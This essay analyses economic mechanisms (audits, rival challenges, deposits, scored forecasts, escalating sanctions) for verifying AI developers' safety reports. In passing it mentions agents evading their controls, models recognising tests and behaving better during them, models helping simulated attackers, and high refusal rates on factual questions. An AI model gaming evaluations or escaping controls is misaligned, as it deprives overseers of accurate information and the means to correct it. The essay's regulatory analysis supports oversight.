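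Suppose three hospitals perform an operation at an average cost of $10,000 and a fourth spends $14,000. If the regulator pays the fourth hospital $10,000, the hospital loses $4,000 on each operation. If it cuts its cost to $8,000, it keeps $2,000. In equilibrium, every firm cuts its costs to the efficient level. Shleifer extends this method to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, and compares it to the way Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

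Under this scheme, a hospital can't raise the price it is paid by spending more, but a developer's report affects whether it can release its model. A safety agency would therefore use the comparison mainly to decide which reports to audit.

Suppose four developers run a common test of 1,000 requests. Three report harmful answers to 2%, 2.5% and 3% of the requests, and the fourth reports 0.1%, which is one harmful answer. If the fourth model really failed 2.5% of the time, the chance of such a good result would be less than one in a billion. Either the model is much safer than the others or something is wrong with the report, so the agency flags it. The test has to be large for this comparison to work. With only 100 requests, a model that fails 2.5% of the time would get a perfect score about 8% of the time, and many flags would be due to luck.

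If the agency audits flagged reports with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the expected penalty for a flagged false report is

0.5 × 0.5 × $1.2 billion = $300 million,

which is well above the $200 million gain. But the extra audits leave fewer for everyone else. If the agency flags about four of the 24 reports a year, it will spend two of its six audits on them on average. It will have four left for the other 20 reports, so p for those falls to 0.2 and the expected penalty for an unflagged false report falls to $120 million. Honesty is then the better choice for a developer that expects a false report to attract a flag more than 44% of the time. Six audits can therefore be enough, although the same six were too few when the agency assigned them entirely at random.

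A dishonest developer can respond by reporting an ordinary number, but this helps only if an ordinary number meets the agency's safety limit. If other developers report failure rates of 2% to 3% and a model must fail less than 1% of the time to be released, a false report low enough to qualify will stand out. If the limit is 4%, a developer whose model fails 6% of the time can report 2.5% and attract no attention.

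The agency could also compare how many incidents developers report. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control. If another developer ran as many agents and reported none, the agency would have reason to ask how carefully that developer had looked. Developers would then gain less by staying silent, although they could still report a plausible number of trivial incidents and leave out a serious one.

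### Bets on what other developers will report

Economists have shown that correlated private information can, in theory, make audits unnecessary. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean (1988) studied a seller who doesn't know how much each bidder values an item. If the valuations are correlated, the seller can offer each bidder a side bet on what the others will say. The bet breaks even on average for a bidder who tells the truth and loses money for one who lies.

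The same approach can be adapted to two developers, A and B. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and A's and B's models are both safe or both dangerous with probability m. A developer that reports a dangerous model makes no bet and doesn't release it. If A reports a safe model, it receives y when B does the same and pays x when B reports a dangerous one. The agency sets the bet so that an honest A breaks even, and a lying A expects to lose its whole gain, G:

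x = mG/(2m − 1) and y = (1 − m)G/(2m − 1).

With a gain of $200 million, the amounts are as follows.

| Probability that both models are safe or both dangerous (m) | A receives if B also reports a safe model | A pays if B reports a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $67 million | $267 million |
| 60% | $400 million | $600 million |
| 51% | $4.9 billion | $5.1 billion |

Slightly larger payments would make lying a losing strategy without the agency having to inspect anything. But this rests on demanding assumptions: the agency and the developers agree on the probabilities, and the developers don't mind risk and are able to pay. In the first row, an honest developer with a safe model would still pay $267 million one time in five because another developer's model was dangerous, and no legislature is likely to accept that.

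The bet also works only if B tells the truth. If both developers always report that their models are safe, each collects $67 million from the agency in addition to its $200 million gain.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), has a similar weakness. It pays people according to how well their reports predict others' reports about the same thing, so it can reward honesty even when nobody can check the answer. Each person does best by telling the truth if the others do, but they can also earn money by all giving the same answer. In an online experiment, Xi Alice Gao and colleagues (2014) found that participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers under peer prediction, while most were honest when their pay didn't depend on agreement.

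Truthful reports are also harder to get if the report decides whether a model can be released. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that states its confidence before a supervisor decides whether to let it act. The paper proves that a score which would otherwise reward accuracy stops doing so once a confident report also wins approval. A developer that wants its model released would have the same reason to exaggerate. Peer prediction therefore seems better suited to outside reviewers who grade the same ambiguous transcript and don't benefit from the release than to developers. The reviewers' judgements should also be more closely correlated than the failure rates of different companies' models.

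### Where the comparison can mislead

With only four comparable developers, two false reports of 0.1% are enough to make the results look evenly divided, so neither liar stands out. The agency could compare results with earlier years or with a few models it tests itself, but both would become outdated as developers released better models.

Developers' test set-ups can also differ more than their models do. A developer that tries harder to provoke harmful answers will report a worse result, so a naive comparison would penalize it for testing well. A common test with fixed settings would reduce this problem. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult" to ensure that results apply outside a test's specific settings. Fixed settings could also suit one company's models better than another's.

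A common test loses its value if developers can train for it, because every model may then score well without being safer. The agency could keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI companies compete for customers partly on test scores. Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between a model's scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, not predictions, and it measured satisfaction rather than safety. Still, secrecy alone may not make a common test a good basis for comparing developers.

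The comparison can also penalize a developer whose model is safer. If audits wrongly condemn honest reports 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, a flagged honest developer can expect to lose 0.5 × 0.1 × $1.2 billion, or $60 million, compared with $24 million for an unflagged one. A developer that had greatly improved its safeguards might therefore prefer to report an average result. To avoid this, the agency could follow Shleifer and adjust for observable differences before it flags anyone. For example, a model that refuses almost every question about biology will give few harmful answers, and the agency can easily check the refusals. The agency could also announce when a developer passes its audit, which would partly compensate unusually safe developers for being audited.

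Public rankings already provide some of this recognition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and used outside testers. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the overall ranking. Credit for broad testing gives developers a reason to look for problems. But rankings also make developers want to look better than their rivals, which could encourage false reports as well as real improvements.

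Collusion may be the most serious weakness. Price-fixing cartels tend to break up because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. If all developers falsely report 0.1%, none has a similar reason to defect, because a developer that honestly reported 2.5% would look worse than its competitors and might lose permission to release its model. Developers might therefore all report favorable numbers without any agreement. They also have legitimate reasons to talk to each other about safety. OpenAI was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

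The agency could make collusion riskier by auditing every similar report once it exposes one as false. Suppose four developers file matching false reports, the agency initially audits each with a probability of 0.25, and an audit exposes a false report half the time. The chance that it exposes at least one is about 41%. If it then audits all the others, each developer's chance of being caught rises from 12.5% to about 27%, and the expected penalty rises from $150 million to about $323 million. The agency would need money in reserve for the extra audits. Leniency for the first developer to confess would make collusion riskier still, as it does in cartels.

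### When competing parties reveal the truth

A rival challenge is a developer's formal right to contest another developer's report with evidence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) provides the theoretical basis. It considers a judge who knows little about the facts and must depend on people with a stake in the decision, and shows that competition between these people can lead even a naive judge to the right decision. If a developer submits only the cleanest of five test runs, a competitor that can prove the other four exist will reveal them, even if the agency suspects nothing.

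This result has strict conditions. The parties must know the facts, and they may withhold evidence but can't forge it. Whenever the judge is about to make a mistake, at least one party must gain by correcting it. Dewatripont and Tirole's work on opposed advocates suggests that such parties may also search harder for evidence than a neutral investigator would. The agency wouldn't need to pay a competitor to search, because delaying a rival would be enough of a reward.

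Rivals only partly meet these conditions. They can test a released model as thoroughly as they like and know which results are plausible, but they can't see how a competitor uses its models internally or how many tests it has run. They may also share the weakness they would expose. A developer whose own model fails a biology test, for example, has little reason to tell the agency that a competitor's model fails it too. Eight developers that expect to deal with one another for years might also avoid challenging one another for fear of retaliation, even without discussing it.

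Challenges could deter lying even if they succeeded only occasionally. In the running example, a rival would need just under a 5% chance of exposing the false report, the same as an employee would.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with terrorist attacks or drug production, usually after just a direct request. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted some attacks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude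 models declined to answer up to 70% of the time.

Both companies therefore published unwelcome findings about a competitor, and praised it where it did better. The exercise also shows why a challenge would need a neutral referee. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and in about 6% of all transcripts GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using the software's tools. Some of the attacks OpenAI used came from people probing OpenAI's own models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

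The tests covered only models that were already on sale, so they provided no information about internal use. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which made bad news about GPT-4o less damaging. The companies had also shown each other their findings before publication to reduce misunderstandings. Nobody was contesting a safety report, and no regulator was waiting to act on the results. A developer might be much less cooperative if its rival's findings could stop a release.

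Access also depended on goodwill. Earlier that August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly breached the terms of service by using Claude while building new models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

A second attempt apparently failed. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported talks about a formal agreement. Two second-hand accounts disagree about the outcome. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a binding contract that would let each company test the other's commercial models but not keep the data, and reported that negotiations were continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that the companies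 had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests two reasons why such deals are hard to make. A tester could use the other model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). A written warning from a rival would also increase a developer's legal risk if it released the model anyway. Elon Musk said the liability "would be enormous". This legal risk is useful to an agency, because a developer that had received a detailed warning would struggle to show that a reassuring statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But few developers will volunteer for such warnings, so accepting challenges would probably have to be compulsory for all of them.

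### Precedents in advertising and arms control

Competitors have challenged each other's advertising for decades. In the United States, a company can ask the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body founded in 1971, to examine a rival's claim. The advertiser must then show that it had adequate evidence. The process is voluntary, but if an advertiser refuses to cooperate, the division can refer it to the Federal Trade Commission. Competitors can also sue. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice maker POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice, even though a federal agency already regulated juice labels. The court reasoned that competitors may notice unfair practices sooner and understand them better than regulators do. A jury later found for Coca-Cola.

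Advertising is well suited to challenges by rivals because anybody can buy the product and test it, and a false claim directly takes sales from competitors. Public claims about a released AI model are similar, but competitors cannot buy the internal model that a safety report describes. The rule that advertisers must prove their claims is also a good precedent for the agency, which could require a challenged developer to produce its test records.

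Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member state that suspects hidden activity in another member's territory can request a challenge inspection of any site there, and the accused state can't refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three quarters of the Council's members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, but it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

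Yet no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 27 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. Inspectors have continued to use less confrontational methods. In January 2026, for example, they visited a Syrian military base with undeclared items, having postponed the visit in 2025 for security reasons and then arranged it with the Syrian authorities (OPCW, 2026).

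States may hold back from requesting inspections because a request can expose the intelligence behind it or provoke a counter-accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing can make the accused state look innocent. AI developers would face similar risks in challenging their rivals. The right to request an inspection may deter some cheating even if nobody dares to use it, but the agency couldn't count on that. It would do better to offer a milder first step, such as a confidential request for clarification that the developer must answer within a fixed time.

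### A procedure for challenges

Under the Convention, only states can request a challenge inspection. If an AI agency copied this rule, developers would depend on governments that might want to protect their own companies, so developers should be able to file challenges themselves. Independent evaluators and companies that have been attacked should have the same right, because they have less to fear from retaliation. Hugging Face, for example, had evidence about OpenAI's agents that no rival had.

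The challenger should have to identify a specific statement in the report and provide evidence that somebody else can check. For a test result, this means giving the same details the agency would require from a developer, including every run. Otherwise the challenger could report only the tests that helped its case. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests. In a test of 100 requests, the model would give five or more harmful answers about 5% of the time. A rival that ran ten such tests would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one result that bad, and could present it as proof that the developer lied. The agency could prevent this by making the challenger register its tests in advance and then repeating the tests itself.

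A deposit would discourage frivolous challenges, as it would weak claims by paid reviewers. Suppose a rival's delay is worth $20 million to the challenger and a weak challenge has a 5% chance of causing it. If the challenge costs $500,000 to prepare, it earns $500,000 on average. A $2 million deposit, lost if the agency finds the challenge frivolous, turns this into an average loss of $1.4 million. The agency should return the deposit when a reasonable challenge fails, since even good evidence can have an innocent explanation. (Deposits on a developer's own safety claims work differently.)

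The deposit would be too small if every challenge automatically delayed the release. If a short delay were worth $5 million to a rival, the same weak challenge would earn it $3.6 million on average. The agency should therefore halt a release only after a quick review finds the evidence serious. The review would need a strict deadline, or a dangerous model could reach customers before it ended.

Protecting secrets is harder. In negotiations over neutral evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take proprietary information to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One proposal would stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Developers would be unlikely to give a competitor's staff the same access. The challenger should therefore submit its evidence and leave the inspection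 to the agency, which would tell the challenger only whether the challenge had succeeded and, in general terms, why.

The accused developer could ask the agency to withhold details from the published decision. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a possible template. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. To limit distillation, the agency could run a challenger's test on its own computers and withhold most of the model's answers from the challenger. It would also need a rule that developers can't cut off a rival's access to a public model because the rival tested it.

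Competition law wouldn't prevent a well-designed system, but it would limit what developers could do together. US officials said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful model for AI safety, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Current and former officials have mostly doubted that AI developers need a special exemption. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was sufficient. An agency can avoid much of the difficulty by collecting reports confidentially and comparing them itself, so that developers don't need to exchange anything.

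A company that files a challenge to hurt a competitor might also worry about an antitrust lawsuit. US law generally protects petitions to the government, even those with a competitive motive, unless they are shams. It's unclear whether this protection would cover petitions to an international agency. The treaty could provide similar protection for challenges that aren't frivolous.

Private settlements between developers would be more dangerous. Two companies could challenge each other and then agree to drop both complaints, which would hide whatever they had found. They could also agree to delay both releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that competitors' agreements to slow development may count as illegal restrictions on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The agency should therefore keep the evidence from any challenge and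 decide for itself whether to continue if the challenger withdraws.

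## Licence menus, deposits and scored risk forecasts

A developer that hides its doubts in a safety report may reveal them when it has to put money on the outcome. In screening, a regulator offers several packages of rules and each firm picks one. If the packages are well designed, firms that know different things about themselves pick different packages, and the regulator can learn about each firm from its choice.

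David Baron and Roger Myerson (1982) analysed how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator can't see. A low-cost firm is tempted to claim high costs so that it can charge more. The best menu removes this temptation, but the regulator must let a low-cost firm keep some extra profit and make a high-cost firm produce less than would otherwise be ideal. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the theory to hidden effort in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). In their menu, an efficient firm accepts a fixed price and keeps what it saves, while a less efficient firm chooses to have the regulator share its costs.

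### A deposit that separates low risk from high

Suppose a low-risk developer has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year and a high-risk developer has a 10% chance. Each knows its own risk, but the agency doesn't. The agency offers light auditing with a large deposit, D, or heavy auditing with a deposit of $100 million. A developer forfeits its deposit if it has a serious incident. Heavy auditing costs a developer an extra $30 million a year in staff time and delays, and tying up money in a deposit costs 3% of the deposit a year.

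A developer whose chance of an incident is q prefers light auditing when

(q + 0.03) × (D − $100 million) < $30 million.

The low-risk developer therefore chooses light auditing if D is below $700 million, and the high-risk developer does so only if D is below about $331 million. With any deposit between these amounts, only the low-risk developer chooses light auditing. With a deposit of $600 million, their expected yearly costs are as follows.

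| | Light auditing, $600 million deposit | Heavy auditing, $100 million deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk developer | $30 million | $35 million |
| High-risk developer | $78 million | $43 million |

The agency can then audit where the risk is. If two of the eight developers in the running example choose heavy auditing, the agency can audit half of their six reports and one in six of the other 18, which still takes six audits. The expected penalty for a false report rises to $300 million under heavy auditing but falls to $100 million under light auditing, so the deposit has to make up the difference. If a false report hides a fault that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an incident, the deposit adds $120 million to the expected loss, bringing it to $220 million, which exceeds the $200 million gain from lying. If the fault adds only 10 points, the expected loss is $160 million and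 lying is still profitable. Deposits can therefore replace audits only for faults that are fairly likely to cause an incident.

The menu also fails if the agency uses the developer's choice against it when deciding on release. The high-risk developer saves $35 million by choosing heavy auditing, but it would choose light auditing if it thought that choosing heavy auditing would raise its chance of losing its $200 million release by at least 18 percentage points. Laffont and Tirole analyse a similar problem, the ratchet effect, in which a firm conceals how efficient it is because the regulator would set tougher terms the next year. The agency would have to commit in advance not to use the choice in its release decisions.

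Even when the agency honours the menu, developers choose from it based on their own estimates of risk. With a $600 million deposit, any developer that estimates its risk at below 3% chooses light auditing, including one whose true risk is 10%. Guerreiro and colleagues find that charges for harm fall short for the same reason.

### Menus proposed for AI

In March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu of two regulatory tracks for AI companies. According to *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of his article, one track offers lighter compliance requirements to a company that gives a certified auditor full access. The other requires no transparency but imposes strict liability, with penalties that match the cost to society. Fryer expects safe companies to choose transparency and risky ones to choose liability, because an audit would ruin a company with something to hide.

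This reverses the deposit menu, in which the safe developer takes on the larger liability, and it depends on very good auditors. Suppose a risky developer has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so strict liability would cost it $1 billion on average. If an auditor has a 50% chance of exposing the danger, and exposure costs the developer $1.2 billion, the transparent track would cost it only $600 million on average. It would therefore choose transparency and hope the auditor missed the danger. A developer that could pay no more than $900 million would choose liability, as Fryer intends, but it would then escape scrutiny for an expected payment of $90 million, less than a tenth of the harm it expected to cause.

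*Liability for misuse of models* describes a similar exchange that Dean Ball has proposed. Licensed private bodies would certify developers that volunteered and audit them once a year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. That protection is worth most to developers whose models are easy to misuse, so the scheme would attract those developers unless certification was hard for them to get.

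### Licences that work like bets

Where a rule can deter non-compliant providers without deterring compliant ones, Singh and colleagues also show how to build it. Each provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, based on its results on the regulator's tests. Every compliant provider must be able to find a licence that more than repays the fee, but no licence may let a non-compliant provider expect to recover it.

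One kind of licence is a running bet. Suppose a compliant model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. The provider's permitted earnings start at the amount of the fee, and the regulator multiplies them by 1.025 after each safe answer and by 0.525 after each harmful one. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time breaks even on average, because

0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1.

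Ignoring the cap, a model that fails 1% of the time earns on average about seven times its fee over 100 requests, while one that fails 10% of the time earns back about 8% of its fee. Providers choose how much to stake on each answer, so a confident provider can stake more.

Singh and colleagues tested a related licence on two image classifiers that distinguished land birds from waterbirds. One had learned to rely too much on image backgrounds and never recovered its fee of 15 units, while the other reached the cap of 250.

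A provider in this scheme makes no claims, so it has no opportunity to lie. But the proof assumes that providers know how their models behave and care only about expected profit. The regulator's tests must also be a fair sample of real use. Otherwise, a provider could win the bet because its model recognised the tests and behaved better during them. The scheme gives the agency no information about internal use or past incidents.

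### An auction for safer models

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) treats regulation as an all-pay auction in which developers compete on safety. Every bidder in such an auction pays its bid, win or lose, just as a developer can't recover what it has spent on safety. The regulator rejects models below a minimum standard and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, and the one with the safer model also wins a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

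They prove that with a minimum standard alone, developers spend just enough to meet it, while with the prize every participant spends more. For example, suppose rivals value the prize at anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer that values it at v million dollars spends an extra v²/200 million dollars (v squared, divided by 200, in millions) beyond what the standard requires, so one that values it at $60 million spends an extra $18 million. The paper reports that compliance spending rises by about 20% and participation by about 15%, but these figures are calculated from assumed valuations, not from data on real companies.

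The proof assumes that more spending always increases safety, that a single score can measure safety, and that the regulator and developers test on the same kind of data. An agency's main difficulty would be learning the scores. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of truthful evaluation to future work and suggest audits and the threat of legal action. If developers reported their own scores, the prize would give them more reason to lie. In the running example, a prize worth $60 million would raise the gain from a false report from $200 million to as much as $260 million, and the fine needed to deter it from $1.6 billion to almost $2.1 billion. The auction is therefore better suited to safety features that the agency can test itself.

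### Paying for accurate forecasts

The agency could also ask each developer for the probability of a serious incident and later charge it according to how wrong the forecast was. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces such rules to Glenn Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950. Its example of an improper rule pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave the actual outcome. Under that rule, a developer that believed an incident had a 20% chance would do best to state 0%.

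Brier's quadratic rule charges the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if an incident occurs and 0 if not. If the developer believes the chance is q and states r, its expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when r equals q. A developer that believes the chance is 20% has an expected loss of 0.16 if it reports 20% and 0.1825 if it reports 5%. On a stake of $1 billion, reporting 5% raises its expected loss by $22.5 million.

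### When the forecast decides the release

Now suppose the agency approves a release only if the forecast is 5% or lower. By stating 5%, the developer gains a release worth $200 million, so the stake would have to exceed about $8.9 billion to make honesty the better choice. Lovén and colleagues derive the general condition for AI agents that need approval to act. Such an agent gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than the weight on the score times the squared gap between the agent's belief and the threshold.

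With a $1 billion stake, a developer that believed the chance was as high as 49% would still state 5%. No realistic stake is large enough to deter a developer whose estimate is just above the limit. If it believes 6% and states 5%, it loses only $100,000 for every $1 billion staked, so deterring it would take a stake of $2 trillion. That lie does little harm, but the agency couldn't tell it from the much bigger lie, because both developers would state 5%.

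These figures assume that the agency can score the forecast whether or not it allows the release. If it blocks the release, the predicted incident may have no chance to happen, and *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary proper scoring rule then no longer ensures honesty.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several fixes from earlier research, including choosing partly at random so that every decision has some chance of being taken whatever the forecast. But an agency could hardly release a model at random after its developer had called it dangerous. Lovén and colleagues add that this fix isn't available when the forecaster has its own stake in approval.

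Another solution is to compensate the forecaster when the decision goes against its interests. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, with advice from a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner. The mayor can remove the forecaster's incentive to lie with a payment that, added to the forecaster's private benefit, produces a proper score. In the running example, the agency could pay $200 million to each developer it turned down, or charge $200 million for each approval. The charge would be easier to fund, but it would take the developer's whole gain from an early release. The agency would also have to know how much the release was worth to the developer. If it were worth $300 million, the developer would still gain $100 million from approval, and the $22.5 million cost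 of lying wouldn't deter it.

The agency could instead base release decisions on tests and audits, and use forecasts only for smaller matters, such as whom to audit. It could ask developers to predict the result of a secret test that the agency would run whatever it decided. If a low forecast saved a developer only $5 million in audit costs, a $1 billion stake would deter it from understating the risk by more than about seven percentage points. But officials who had read a forecast of 20% would find it hard to ignore when deciding on the release, and developers would expect this. Like peer prediction, scored forecasts would probably work better with outside evaluators who gained nothing from the release.

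### Rare events and limited funds

A quadratic score gives developers little reason to be accurate about rare events. A developer that believes the chance of such an event is 1% but states 0.1% expects to lose only $81,000 on a $1 billion stake. A logarithmic score punishes this understatement more heavily, but the possible loss has no upper limit, so a developer might owe more than it could pay.

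The agency would also wait a long time for evidence. A developer that files three forecasts a year, each with a true risk of 1%, would have an incident about once every 33 years. The agency could learn faster by asking for forecasts of more common events, such as agents evading their controls. But developers record most of these events themselves, so they could make a forecast come true by leaving some out.

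Deposits avoid one weakness of fines, because the agency already holds the money when an incident happens. This works only if the deposit is real money. US law requires coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring mined land, but some states accepted the companies' own promises to pay. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, such promises covered more than $2 billion of restoration costs.

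A cash deposit of $600 million would exclude many start-ups from light auditing, however safe they were, so the menu would sort developers partly by wealth. A bank or insurer could put up the money for a fee that reflected the risk, but it would have to judge that risk itself.

### What counts as an incident

A deposit gives a developer a strong reason to hide an incident. Let t be the chance that a hidden incident comes to light, and suppose the developer then loses both its deposit and the fine, F. If it would lose the whole deposit by reporting the incident, it reports only when

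t × (F + D) > D.

With a $1.2 billion fine and a $600 million deposit, disclosing an incident is less expensive than concealing it only if t, the chance that a concealed incident comes to light, exceeds one third. Light auditing provides only a one-in-twelve chance of detection, so the menu would discourage disclosure unless victims or employees were likely to speak up. The agency could return most of the deposit to developers that reported promptly, but high-risk developers would then be more willing to choose light auditing. Deposits are therefore best reserved for incidents that outsiders are likely to notice.

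Developers would also dispute whether an event qualified. With $600 million at stake, a developer could afford years of litigation over whether a hacked server counts as damaged property. LawAI's proposed list of observable events would leave less to argue about, and the agency could appoint arbitrators before any incident.

Exact definitions can also fail to cover the harm they were meant for, or cover it too late. In 2017 the World Bank issued pandemic bonds. Investors would lose money if an outbreak met precise conditions on deaths, spread and timing. The bonds released about $196 million for poor countries in the spring of 2020, after Covid-19 had spread around the world. A developer whose agents had broken into another company's systems might keep its deposit because the definition of harm required physical damage.

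## Escalating sanctions when there are few developers

Paying a fine or losing a deposit punishes a developer for what it has already done. Under responsive regulation, the agency's next step also depends on how the developer behaves after a problem is found. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) advise a regulator to begin with persuasion, escalate if the firm doesn't cooperate, step down once the firm has repaired the fault, and keep a severe sanction in reserve. They depict these responses as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. In their example, the steps above persuasion are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and its permanent loss.

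Braithwaite had studied drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Some managers made costly improvements even when they faced almost no risk of punishment, because the law required it or because they thought it was right. Others cared only about profit, and many acted from both motives at different times. Threats can provoke resistance from a conscientious manager, but trusting a cynical one invites cheating. Starting with persuasion lets the regulator find out which kind of manager it is dealing with. It is also cheaper, since inspectors who always prosecute may spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

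Persuasion can also help inspectors get information. Safety managers sometimes took a friendly inspector aside and pointed out problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. An AI agency would need this kind of help to learn how developers use their models internally.

Intermediate sanctions matter because a regulator can rarely use a drastic one. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, the station can safely ignore smaller demands. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a heavier sanction at the top, with graded steps below it, lets a regulator settle more cases by persuasion. A survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group with enormous powers they hardly ever used, but it couldn't establish whether these regulators were more effective.

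### When future treatment is worth more than a lie

This approach is based on the theory of repeated games. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can gain in a single round by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The agency plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying what the firm did in the previous round.

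Let t be the firm's payoff from evading the rules while the agency trusts it, c its payoff when both cooperate, and h its payoff when both are hostile. Let w be the value today of one dollar in the next round. Permanent cooperation is better than permanent evasion when

c/(1 − w) > t + wh/(1 − w), or w > (t − c)/(t − h).

Scholz's example is based on two California pollution cases and uses partly invented figures. Compliance costs the firm $2 million a year if both sides cooperate, $3 million if they fight and $1 million if the firm cheats a trusting agency. The firm should cooperate if w, the weight it gives next year's costs relative to this year's, is above 0.5. A firm with a 20% cost of capital has a w of about 0.8, so it should cooperate.

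Scholz assumes that the agency learns of every evasion at the end of the round. In the running example, the agency exposes only one false report in eight. Suppose a developer has one opportunity a year to file such a report, and that being caught means strict supervision from the next year onwards, at a cost of C a year. Honesty pays when

p × d × C × w/(1 − w) > G − p × d × F.

The right-hand side is the $50 million the developer expects to gain after allowing for the fine. If w is 0.8, C must exceed $100 million. The heavy auditing in the deposit example cost a developer only $30 million a year, so strict supervision would also have to include a heavier burden, such as slower releases.

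Ending strict supervision after one year would weaken the deterrent, because that year would have to cost the developer more than $500 million. Impatience is a bigger problem. If w were 0.5, even permanent supervision would have to cost more than $400 million a year. Scholz's w also depends on how likely the firm thinks another round is. A developer that expects its next release to decide the race, or that will run out of money without it, has a w close to zero, and no promise or threat about future treatment will keep it honest.

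The developer must also be able to trust the agency. In Scholz's example, the firm does worst, at $4 million, when it pays for a better solution and the agency then insists on the legally required equipment as well. A developer would be in a similar position if it volunteered its test logs and the agency fined it for every technical fault in them.

### A pyramid for reporting failures

The steps below are one way to apply the pyramid to safety reports. The last column gives the European Commission's closest equivalent power under the AI Act.

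| Step | What the agency does | When it goes further | Closest EU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks why a log lists five test runs and the report only one | The developer doesn't answer, or its records contradict its answer | Request for information (Article 91) |
| Correction order | Sets a date for a corrected report | The developer misses the date | Request to comply (Article 93) |
| Published non-compliance | Names the developer and the missing information | The information is still missing | No separate step |
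| Audit of every report | Audits all three of the developer's reports each year | An audit exposes another false report | Evaluation of the model (Article 92) |
| Fine | Fines the developer for each false report | The developer doesn't pay, or lies again | Fine (Article 101) |
| Restricted release | Blocks new models or limits who may use them | The developer breaks the restriction | Restriction (Article 93) |
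| Exclusion | Asks member states to keep the developer's models off their markets | | Withdrawal or recall (Article 93) |

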